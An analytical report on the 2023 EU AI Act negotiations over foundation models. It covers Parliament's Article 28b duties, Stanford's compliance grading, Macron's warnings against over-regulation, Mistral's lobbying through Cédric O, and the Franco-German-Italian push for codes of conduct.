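# Macron's 2023 warnings against over-regulating AI and the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models

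## The AI Act in mid-2023 and Parliament's rules for foundation models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In 2023, while the EU's institutions were negotiating its text, they split over whether it should place binding duties on the companies that build foundation models. These are models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that a developer trains on broad data and other firms can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament voted for binding duties on 14 June. That same day, French president Emmanuel Macron warned Europe against starting with regulation, and by November his government had joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead.

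### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The Council, where ministers of the member states sit, and the Parliament, which voters elect directly, then each amend the draft and settle their positions. Negotiations begin only after both have finished. The Council completed its version of the AI Act first and, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022) noted, had to wait for Parliament to settle its position. In the negotiations, called trilogues, representatives of the Council, Parliament and Commission meet in private to work out a single text, which then goes back to Parliament and the Council for a formal vote.

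To pass in the Council, the AI Act needed the support of 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking it required at least four states with more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy together have close to half the population, so they could have blocked the Act with one more ally.

The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and its draft law in April 2021, according to the timeline in Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Parliament's vote in June 2023 added a third version, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted, and allowed the trilogues to begin. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) predicted a final law around the turn of the year.

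### Rules by level of risk

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated uses of AI and largely left the underlying technology alone. The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) prints the draft's wording beside Parliament's changes. Under recital 14, the rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks that an AI system can create. The draft proposed banning a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It allowed a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring and the handling of asylum applications, but set requirements for data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some other systems had only to meet transparency rules, such as the requirement that a chatbot's provider make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. For everything else, the draft encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

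A system's "intended purpose" determines whether it is high-risk, and the high-risk requirements also take that purpose into account.

A foundation model has no single intended purpose in this sense. The same model can write birthday poems and help a bank decide who gets a loan. Under the 2021 scheme, the bank's software supplier would have to explain the training data and testing to the authorities, but only the model's developer has the training data, and the developer might have no obligations. The supplier could refuse to build on a model it can't vouch for, or bargain for the information, but Parliament argued in recital 60g that downstream firms have no control over how a foundation model is developed, which leaves them on the weaker side of a power imbalance.

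The Council had already tried to deal with the problem in its December 2022 position, which contained a new part on "general purpose AI systems". It adopted the position six days after ChatGPT came out, so almost all of the drafting was done before the release. Technology's Legal Edge (2022), a legal blog, explained the term with the examples of speech and image recognition software, which gives some idea of what people had in mind. The requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general purpose systems that might become part of one, but only after the Commission had studied the effects and specified in an implementing act (a secondary rule that it adopts under the supervision of the member states) how the requirements should apply.

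This postponed the hard decisions and did not satisfy industry. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, complained that broad rules for general-purpose systems contradicted the law's risk-based approach. So people were already arguing that Europe should regulate uses rather than models well before Parliament wrote its own rules. Parliament nonetheless went further up the supply chain than the Council had. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to national ambassadors from late in the negotiations, the Council addressed systems and left the details to implementing acts, while Parliament addressed the models themselves, before anyone built them into a product, and wrote the requirements into the law.

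### Article 28b, duty by duty

Parliament's rules for foundation models are mainly in a new article, 28b. Parliament defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition excludes simpler models that can be used only for a narrow set of applications.

Before putting a foundation model on the market, its provider had to do seven things.

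The provider had to show that it had identified, reduced and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to do this before and throughout development, and to document any risks it could not remove. The article mentions involving independent experts as one suitable method but does not require it.

The provider could use only datasets subject to "appropriate" governance, which meant checking whether the sources were suitable, looking for bias, and mitigating any bias found.

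The broadest duty required the model to achieve, throughout its life cycle, appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can work out why it produces what it does), corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. The provider had to check this through evaluation, documented analysis and extensive testing. Nobody in 2023 knew how to make a large language model interpretable to any agreed standard, so much depended on what a regulator would accept as "appropriate", a word that occurs six times in these first three duties.

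Providers also had to design models so that their energy and resource use could be measured and logged. Once technical standards existed for cutting energy use, resource use and waste, providers had to apply them.

The provider also had to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions so that companies building on the model could meet their own obligations. It had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. It also needed a quality management system, an internal procedure for making sure that it complied with the article and could prove it.

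Finally, it had to register the model in an EU database. This was less of a formality than it sounds. The entry had to describe the data sources, the model's capabilities and limits, the foreseeable risks and the measures against them, the computing power and training time, benchmark results, and the outcome of internal and external tests. For each risk left unmitigated, the provider had to explain why. (The annex that lists all this cites the wrong paragraph of Article 28b, one of several slips in the text. GPT-4 had come out while members were still working on their compromises.)

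Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, had three further duties, as did any company that specialised someone else's foundation model into a generative system. They had to make sure people knew they were interacting with an AI system, train the model with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. The summary is harder to produce than it looks, because copyright in Europe arises automatically, without registration, and covers most of what a developer scrapes from the web. The article does not define how much detail is sufficient.

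These duties were still moderate compared with the rules for high-risk systems. According to Recital 60g, they do not make foundation models high-risk. According to Recital 60h, methods for outside auditing were still under development, and internal assessment was acceptable for the time being. The main difficulty for a company reading the text in June 2023 was estimating the cost of compliance. Depending on how strict the standards turned out to be, Article 28b might have required only a few more documents or prevented the company from releasing a model at all.

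### Who had to comply, and what they risked

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote, reports 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The vote covered several hundred amendments, most of them unrelated to foundation models, so the majority does not show how much support Article 28b had. The vote set Parliament's position for negotiations but did not make the amendments law.

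The duties fell on providers, wherever they were based. Peters (2023), in *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version*, stressed that the Act would apply to companies outside the EU whose systems were used in the EU, so it would cover OpenAI and Google even though they were based in California. A business that only used a model had no obligations under Article 28b.

Parliament's rules for foundation models had no size threshold, so a start-up's first model would have had the same duties as GPT-4. Parliament defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources above a very high threshold, but it attached no extra duties to them. A new AI Office would only issue guidance on where the threshold lay and keep a record of the runs it knew about.

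Parliament's rules for foundation models also covered open-source ones. Parliament advertised an exemption for open-source AI components as a measure to support innovation, but the sentence after the exemption excludes foundation models, and Article 28b repeats that the duties apply to models under free and open-source licences. *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?*, a commentary from Open Future, a think tank that works on open access to digital resources, doubted that the exemption covered much beyond components that do nothing on their own. It predicted a significant burden that open-source developers would find very difficult to meet. Releasing a harmful model for free does not make it less harmful, but the objection has some merit. A volunteer project that publishes a model has no customers to pass the cost on to and no way to monitor what people do with the files they download.

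The maximum fine for breaches was €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, compared with €40 million or 7% for prohibited practices. Since 2% of turnover exceeds €10 million only when a company turns over more than €500 million a year, the maximum for every smaller company was €10 million, even if it had no revenue. Authorities had to take a company's size and turnover into account when setting the actual fine.

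### Stanford's grading

The day after the vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), which tried to measure how far the companies were from meeting these rules. They graded company practice in June 2023 against a draft that later changed a good deal.

They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in Parliament's text and picked the 12 that an outsider could judge from public information. They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, for a maximum total of 48, and used these scales to score the flagship models of ten providers. Two of them scored everything separately, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the whole team then settled the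 differences.

No model came close to full marks. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience research collaboration, scored highest with 36. Tech Brew (2023) reported 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous scored lowest, each with fewer than 10 points according to Techzine's *Research*.

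Most providers fell short on copyrighted data, energy and computing, risk mitigation, and evaluation. None explained which risks it had left unmitigated and why. Open developers did well on disclosing data and computing resources, where EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got 19 out of 20 points. Closed developers did better on deployment, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can control and document how people use it. PaLM 2 got 11 out of 12 points in that area.

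Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. Their main evidence is that taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42. This is a fair argument about disclosure, since for most items some company was already doing what the draft demanded. But the total combines the strengths of a closed company and an open one, and no provider had managed both.

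The researchers also did not measure the cost of compliance, which critics of the draft cared about most. A company that published nothing scored zero whether the remedy was an afternoon of writing or a year of engineering. The researchers left out ten requirements, including some of the most substantive, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the scores therefore understate how hard full compliance would be. The grades can't show that Article 28b was cheap or that it was ruinous.

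Two European companies, Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI, were involved in most of what followed. Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, sold its Luminous models mainly to German businesses and public bodies. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up whose founders had come from Google DeepMind and Meta, was only a few weeks old and had no product when it raised about €105 million in June 2023. That was too early for Stanford to grade it. In September it released its first model for anyone to download. Under Parliament's text, that release would have had to meet every requirement on the Article 28b list, from the risk documentation to the copyright summary.

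## What Macron argued in 2023 and who else argued it

### The exchange at VivaTech

On the day of the vote, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, Arthur Mensch, complained to Macron about Parliament's text. They were on stage at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, where four entrepreneurs each had one question for the president. In the translated transcript from French Tech Journal's *Macron Explains France's AI Strategy At Viva Tech* (2023), Mensch asks how France and Europe plan to help European champions emerge. He thought regulation was necessary but saw "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation" in the parliamentary discussions as they stood.

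In a 16-minute answer, Macron recalled France's €1.5 billion national AI strategy of 2018. He said France was well placed in continental Europe and a little behind Britain, while the United States and China were moving much faster. The law firm Kramer Levin quotes him as wanting Europe to take part in regulation "with the broadest possible scope", because a tighter scope would make the rules more rigid. His meaning is unclear, since a law with a broad scope usually covers more companies. He may have meant general principles instead of detailed duties, or rules that more countries would share. The same day, he called for wider talks that would include Britain and the United States, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2023).

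His worst case was a Europe that invested much less than the Americans and the Chinese, produced no leading companies, and decided to "start with regulation". AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023) also reports that he had encouraged the EU to pass AI rules as soon as possible. So in June he was objecting to regulation without investment.

He also complained that Europe was "regulating too slowly", and that by the time the rules came out they would rest on knowledge that was "almost already obsolete". His complaints that the law was both too slow and too early would be consistent if he wanted a short law that Europe could pass quickly and revise as the technology changed, though he didn't quite say that. He was "very cautious" about making the rules "too rigid", but he didn't name a duty for Parliament to drop in any of these reports.

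### What the €500 million paid for

Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, reported Macron's promise to "invest like crazy". The main figure was €500 million to "create champions".

The champions were to be universities. According to the French government's *France 2030* (2023), a press release from two days later, the whole €500 million was for a competition called IA-cluster, in which an international jury would choose five to ten centres of AI research and training. The government wanted at least three French institutions in the world's top 50 for AI and twice as many highly trained specialists. Companies like Mistral would not receive the money, though they might hire the graduates.

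The funds for companies were smaller. The government set aside €40 million for open datasets and other shared resources for generative AI, and €25 million to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, put up €50 million for generative AI start-ups. Mistral had just raised more from private investors than the start-up and open-data schemes were worth together. The government also promised more computing power on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, and this may have helped new AI developers more than the grants did.

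It is hard to tell how much of the €500 million was new. It came out of France 2030, an existing €54 billion investment programme, and the government presented it as part of the 2018 AI strategy. That strategy had entered a second phase in November 2021, with €1.5 billion of public money over five years. The press release doesn't separate new money from money in earlier plans, so the €500 million can't simply be added to the €1.5 billion. In May 2024 the French government awarded €360 million to nine clusters, with the largest grants going to universities in Paris and Grenoble.

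### From "too rigid" to "not a good idea"

Macron became more specific on 17 November, in a video message to a start-up event in Paris. Two French billionaires, Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt were there to launch Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory with almost €300 million in funding. AFP's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that he told them regulation had to be "controlled, not punitive" and that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves". A law that regulated only uses would have excluded the duties Parliament wanted to impose on models. France, Germany and Italy proposed their codes of conduct the same month.

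Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister and by then a shareholder in Mistral, later defended the principle before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). Using a comparison he credited to the engineer Luc Julia, he said that no law regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting someone with one. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, answered that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike. Hammers are also regulated. Under EU product-safety law, a manufacturer is responsible if the head flies off in normal use, whatever the buyer was building. The comparison is therefore a better argument against heavy duties on models than against any duties at all.

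Macron made his harshest remarks in Toulouse on 11 December, three days after negotiators had agreed to keep some binding rules for models. Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* quotes him as saying "We are very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and warning that Europe could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". He said that the British, his closest rivals, would not have these restrictions, and that Europe would have to revisit the rules if it lost leaders or pioneers because of them. He again had Mistral in mind, according to DataEthics.eu's *How the EU became world champion in democratic regulation of artificial intelligence*.

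In the rest of the speech, as quoted, Macron objected to Europe regulating AI before its competitors did while it trailed them, and he asked for a review if the rules did damage. Brussels Signal's headline is broader, applying "not a good idea" to AI regulation as a whole.

### Testing the argument

Together, his statements make an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Europe is behind the United States and China in AI.
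2. Duties on models weigh most on new firms, and Europe's model developers are new firms.
3. Their rivals abroad have no such duties.
4. So Europe will end up regulating a technology that it no longer makes.

Europe was already behind in AI in 2023, before the AI Act bound anyone, so the Act can't have caused the gap that Macron described. Europe is still behind, and The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) reports that between 70 and 80% of Europeans used American AI models in August 2026.

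Replying to Macron's criticism at the end of December 2023, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, acknowledged that European technology firms had less access to venture capital than American ones, as ANSA (2024) reported. When she left office the following year, she told MLex that the lack of a capital market held Europe back more than excessive regulation. O largely agrees. He told the inquiry that Europe's first problem was money. Its venture capital had grown from about a fifteenth of the American level to a third by 2022, he said, but he feared it had fallen back again with the AI boom. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had overseen the 2021 draft, told the same inquiry that Europe's many languages and national rulebooks were to blame, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 26* (2026). Those barriers explain the absence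 of a European Facebook better than that of a European OpenAI, which needed chips and billions of dollars before a mass market.

Regulation could still widen the gap, and the claim about new firms is the best reason to think it might. Much of compliance costs about the same whether a company has twenty employees or a hundred thousand. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, said in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023) that "the Googles of this world" had "an armada of lawyers", while start-ups might think twice about doing anything, or doing it in Europe. Parliament's text made this worse because it had no size threshold.

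But most AI start-ups build on someone else's foundation model rather than training their own, so they are among the downstream firms that Parliament wanted to protect. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and his co-signatories took Parliament's side in Le Monde's *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). They argued that model providers of any nationality had to share responsibility and that exempting them would harm European innovation. O's present company, which has about thirty people, is a good example of a downstream firm. It makes educational products and specialises models that others produce. Macron's premise holds for Mistral in 2023 and for the few firms like it. Whether the rules would have helped or hurt the rest depends on whether the benefit of the documentation they would have received outweighed the burden of the duties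 that came with adapting a model.

Breton replied four days after VivaTech, in the statement *Artificial intelligence* (Breton, 2023), that regulation gives start-ups "the legal certainty they need to innovate". For systems like ChatGPT, though, he mentioned only transparency obligations, so he was defending lighter rules than Parliament had just adopted. In a European Commission (2023) statement in December, he called the final deal a "launchpad" for start-ups. Vestager added that the Act would create market confidence, the idea being that customers buy AI more readily when they know what its maker has checked. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *EU Competition Chief Defends AI Act After Macron's Attack* (2023), she said it would "not harm innovation and research, but actually enhance it".

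Legal certainty helps a small company, but a law provides it only if the company can tell what counts as compliance. A start-up in 2023 couldn't tell, because duties depended on the word "appropriate". Table.Media's *AI Act could scare off investors* (2023) reported that private investors were hesitant that September because they didn't know what the Act would mean for the industry. This fits Macron's warning, though it is equally a reason to finish the law and write it clearly. O told the inquiry that an uncertain rule was worse for an entrepreneur than a strict one, and that contradictions between the AI Act and EU data-protection law had left companies unsure which to follow. If O is right, Breton correctly saw that start-ups need certainty, but the Act didn't give them enough of it.

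The claim that rivals had no such duties was true of Britain but less true of China, where binding rules on public generative AI services, including rules requiring political censorship, took effect in August 2023. In October 2023, US President Biden ordered developers of the very largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but this requirement was far lighter than Article 28b and applied to hardly any developers.

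More importantly, OpenAI would have to meet the same duties as Mistral to sell in France. Breton dismissed the threat that American companies would leave ("No companies will do that"), since the EU was the biggest digital market, and OpenAI withdrew its threat, as AI Business' *France* noted. Macron's point holds only for timing. An American company can launch at home, earn money, and come to Europe once its lawyers are ready, while a French company that depends on its home market has to deal with the European rules from the start. This disadvantage is real, but smaller than the comparison with Britain suggests.

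Macron's conclusion that Europe would be regulating things it no longer makes depends on the rules being costly enough to drive developers out, and nobody had measured those costs. If he also meant that there is no point in regulating other people's products, the argument is weak, because the EU does this all the time. It sets safety rules for imported toys and electronics. Its data-protection law binds American companies and has served as a model for other countries, which Ringe counted as a possible advantage of moving first. France did not object when the EU wrote rules for large online platforms, most of them American. O negotiated those rules as a minister and still calls them excellent. He says they differ from the AI Act's model rules because they apply to companies with a great many users, while the model rules apply to a technology whatever the size of the firm.

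O's better argument is about power. He told the inquiry that regulation always comes too late and that Europe can't defend its values without European companies, whatever laws it passes. One can accept this and still want legal obligations for models, but it explains why Macron cared so much about a company that had no product in June.

### The open letter and the French government

More than 150 executives, including Meta's chief AI scientist and the heads of Renault and Siemens, made a similar argument to Macron's in an open letter to the EU on 30 June. They warned that Parliament's text would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty", and that innovative companies could move abroad and investors could withdraw their money from European foundation models. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the rest to an expert body that would adapt as the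 technology changed.

Renault and Siemens signed the letter even though they would mostly buy or adapt models, which complicates the reply that duties on developers protect the firms downstream. They complained of disproportionate costs and liability for those "developing and implementing" such systems. They may have misjudged their own interest, or feared that the duties would reach them too. The letter shows what large employers wanted governments to hear, but it contains no estimate of what compliance would cost.

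The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had called Parliament's position "excessive" before the vote. He argued that Europe needed to develop its own generative models within months to avoid depending on foreign ones for decades. But he also complained that the draft neglected intellectual property, disinformation and privacy. O, by then outside government, went further and said that Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits the emergence" of European large language models.

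### Cédric O

O had been close to Macron for years. According to the PRAIRIE Institute, a Paris AI research centre, he was treasurer of Macron's 2017 presidential campaign, then an adviser to Macron and the prime minister, and became minister for digital affairs in March 2019. He left government in May 2022. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that by July he had set up a company, Nopeunteo, of which he is the only shareholder.

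In April 2023 O became a co-founder of Mistral and a shareholder through Nopeunteo, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. The chair of the inquiry read out these facts at the 2026 hearing, and O, who was under oath, did not dispute them. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) also describes him as an early adviser and major shareholder. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 with O in charge of EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also says he was one of three people who initiated the executives' letter. He and Mensch sat on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

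The conflict-of-interest dispute concerns limits that France's transparency authority, the HATVP, placed on him when he left office. He was barred for three years from lobbying or owning shares in the technology sector, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) says the lobbying ban covered only his former colleagues in the French government. If so, work in Brussels might not have breached it, though a seat on a government committee comes closer to a breach. The group also repeats reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million. Mistral was a private company, so unless he had sold the shares, this was a gain on paper.

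On 20 December 2023 the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O in the Sénat (2023) of weakening France's position on the AI Act to the benefit of American giants, and of failing to declare Mistral to the HATVP. Barrot replied that policing conflicts of interest was the HATVP's job, that the government had listened to everyone, and that private interests had not dictated France's position. In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, which is not a finding against him.

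O told the inquiry in 2026 that his views hadn't changed "one iota" between government and Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him in 2022, still a minister, telling a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. That is consistent with his later objections, because the 2022 draft mainly regulated uses of AI, and O still calls that version balanced. He even regrets the recent delay to the high-risk rules, which would apply to his own company's products for children. His account of the timing is less convincing, because he testified that the provisions he objected to were added in September 2023, but he had been publicly attacking Parliament's text since June.

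### Access and influence

The evidence that Mistral had access is strong. Bloomberg (2023) listed Mensch and Charles Gorintin, another of Mistral's founding advisers, among the guests at an Élysée meeting on AI shortly before VivaTech. A little over two months after the company's creation, its representatives had met the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act, which is access that few start-ups without a product get.

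There is less evidence that this access changed French policy. The most direct is a post by Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, after he attended a dinner with Macron. Polu wrote that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats the post as a sign of influence on the AI Act, but the part it quotes doesn't identify the announcement, and much of what Macron announced that June was funding.

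France's later position resembled what Mistral wanted, but France had other reasons to hold it. Macron had wanted French AI champions since 2018, and European employers had objected to broad rules for general-purpose systems before Mistral existed. A government with those aims would have been receptive to Mistral's case whoever presented it. Mistral may have influenced France's position by supplying the detail and the urgency, but showing that would require internal French drafts from before and after the meetings. Access alone doesn't prove influence. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 78% of senior Commission officials' AI meetings in 2023 as meetings with corporate interests, yet Breton and Vestager still defended the law.

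Mistral's lobbying drew further suspicion in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in the company and a deal to offer its models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, pointed out that Mistral had therefore been negotiating with an American giant while lobbying for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front. A French finance ministry official told Reuters that the government hadn't known about the deal and denied that France had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf (*France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says*, 2024). The overlap in dates is good evidence that Mistral had an undisclosed interest, but it isn't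 evidence that the French government knew about it. Mistral also had its own reasons to fight Article 28b.

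## How the rules changed between the November paper and the December deal

### The Spanish presidency's tiers

Negotiators were already moving away from Article 28b when France, Germany and Italy backed codes of conduct in November 2023. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU that autumn, so it drafted the compromises and negotiated with Parliament for the member states. In a Council note of 17 October, Spain proposed varying the duties according to a model's capability and a product's reach.

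Under this plan, every developer of a foundation model would document the model and its training, evaluate it against benchmarks, and give the companies building on it information and a chance to test it. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to set up a system for reducing risks, undergo independent audits, and let outsiders red-team the model (try to make it misbehave). Finished products such as ChatGPT would also need red-teaming and a risk system once they had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. As a last resort, a new AI Office could suspend a model.

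Nobody had a reliable test for "very capable", so Spain suggested using the amount of computation used to train a model. It gave no figure yet, but wanted one that matched the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold could argue that it shouldn't count as "very capable". The heavier duties would mostly have fallen on American companies, and after the trilogue of 24 October a deal along these lines seemed close, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

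In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement from the day of that trilogue, Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories wrote that they were not opposed to tiers. They objected to the extra paperwork and to the computing threshold, which they thought would need constant updating and be easy to get around. They also claimed that computation has no correlation with capability, which is overstated, because more computation has generally produced more capable models within the same generation, though it is a poor guide to risk. As a compromise, the signatories proposed documentation for all models, plus outside red-teaming and independent audits for any developer that kept its model closed.

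Spain meanwhile made its proposal tougher. On 7 November it suggested giving the Commission exclusive power to investigate compliance with certain duties, demand access to models and impose sanctions, according to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). It also wanted to abolish the exemptions for open-source models, according to Mangin's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, at a time when Mistral's only model was open.

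The talks broke down within days. On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models in a Council working group, and Parliament's negotiators then walked out of a meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that as he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

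### The non-paper

Italy, France and Germany circulated their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), on Saturday 18 November, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The paper rests on the principle Macron had stated in his video message the day before, that the law should regulate applications of AI "and not the technology as such". The governments accepted rules for general-purpose systems, meaning products, but opposed binding rules for the underlying models, calling such rules "un-tested norms". They also opposed a two-tier scheme for models, which ruled out Spain's compromise.

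The governments instead wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow principles from the G7's talks on AI. The mandatory part was the model card, a fact sheet that many developers already published with their models. Every foundation model would need one explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments gave as examples the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the intended use, possible limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. The contents would follow "best practices within the developers community", so developers would largely set their own standard.

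Under the November paper, a governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code of conduct, and the governance body would publish suspected violations.

Under the November paper, no sanctions would apply at first. A sanction system "could" follow after an observation period of unstated length, but only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules, someone reported the breaches and the developers failed to fix them. The authorities would first have to analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment. Creating the system would presumably have meant amending the Act, which took more than two and a half years to get from proposal to political agreement.

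It is unclear how much of this would have been mandatory. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, relying on Reuters, describes rules that would bind only the companies that signed up to them. But the paper requires a card for every foundation model, and only a law could impose that on a company that refused.

The claim that risk lies in applications also fits badly with the rest of the paper. The governments wanted red-teaming results on the model card and wanted the codes to secure models "against abuse", which makes sense only if some of the risk is in the model. A model that will explain how to break into a hospital's network will do so in every product built on it, unless each product's maker blocks it.

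### Why Berlin and Rome joined

Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". His party, the liberal FDP, was part of the governing coalition and wanted lighter rules. Germany also had an AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, which had just secured funding commitments of $500 million. Aleph Alpha lobbied the German government as Mistral lobbied the French one, according to unnamed sources in a wire report carried by Insurance Journal (2024). Yet the German government opposed regulation more strongly than Aleph Alpha had in public. In its October statement, the company accepted documentation duties and even outside audits, but three weeks later the government opposed any binding rules on models.

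The three governments also argued, according to The Decoder, that if a code bound only the big providers, most of them American, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and take their business elsewhere. This argument is odd alongside a warning about the burden of regulation, because it depends on customers valuing a supplier that has to follow rules, which was Vestager's case for the Act.

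Italy's motives are less clear. The paper gives the same reasons for all three countries, and Italy had no model developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The general argument about administrative burdens may have been enough to persuade the Italian government.

### The case against self-regulation

Jascha Bareis of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology asked how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) wrote that the proposal amounted to lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. This is a little unfair, because the governments provided for a body that could look at the model cards. But they didn't require it to, and they gave it no access to the models, so it would have had no good way to check whether a card was true.

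Bareis also argued that the proposal moved all the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of firms and public agencies that adapt their models. "All" is an exaggeration, but the proposal would have shifted costs in that direction, because firms building high-risk products would still have had to meet the Act's requirements with little information about the underlying model beyond a model card.

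In its 1 December review of the positions, Stanford CRFM (2023) noted that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, also wanted requirements on foundation models. It noted too that Mistral complained of the burden and that other developers opposed the two-tier scheme through the trade association DigitalEurope. The Alliance's position weakens the claim that France was defending small companies in general.

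The Stanford researchers also roughly estimated the cost of each transparency duty. They judged that most would have "minimal cost", since developers already track their computing and evaluate their models, and that describing the data sources, summarising the data and explaining the risks would have "some cost". They challenged developers to identify any duties that were especially onerous. But these estimates are informal and leave out the cost of legal staff, which large companies have and start-ups lack. The researchers said they could not confidently estimate the cost of stricter duties on high-impact models.

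Researchers published two appeals in the last days of November. One appeared in Le Monde on the 27th, signed by fourteen specialists including Yoshua Bengio and the roboticist Raja Chatila. They feared that if model developers escaped responsibility, industries whose reputation depends on reliable components, such as aircraft, cars and health care, would have to answer alone for failures in models they hadn't built. They thought it very uncertain how developers would apply a voluntary code, and that complying with a binding law would show customers they could trust young European developers. They overstated Parliament's proposal when they wrote that independent experts would have to test the models, since Article 28b mentioned such experts only as one option.

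The next day, AI experts sent a letter to the German government. Bareis quotes their warning that if foundation models were left out, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure".

### Parliament's response and the Commission's compromise

An unnamed Parliament official called the non-paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Parliament's negotiators rejected the proposal, but with the three largest countries opposed, statutory rules on models had no prospect of a qualified majority in the Council, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) pointed out. Parliament and the three countries could each block the law, but neither side could pass its own version. Spain's Council presidency ended in December and the European elections were due the following June, so a long stalemate might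 have killed the Act.

On 19 November, the day after the non-paper, the Commission proposed a compromise that adopted the governments' preferred instruments but made them part of a binding law. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and made the model card a legal duty. It kept stricter obligations for models with "systemic risk", which would at first be identified by computing power, and added codes of practice to help developers comply. It didn't mention sanctions.

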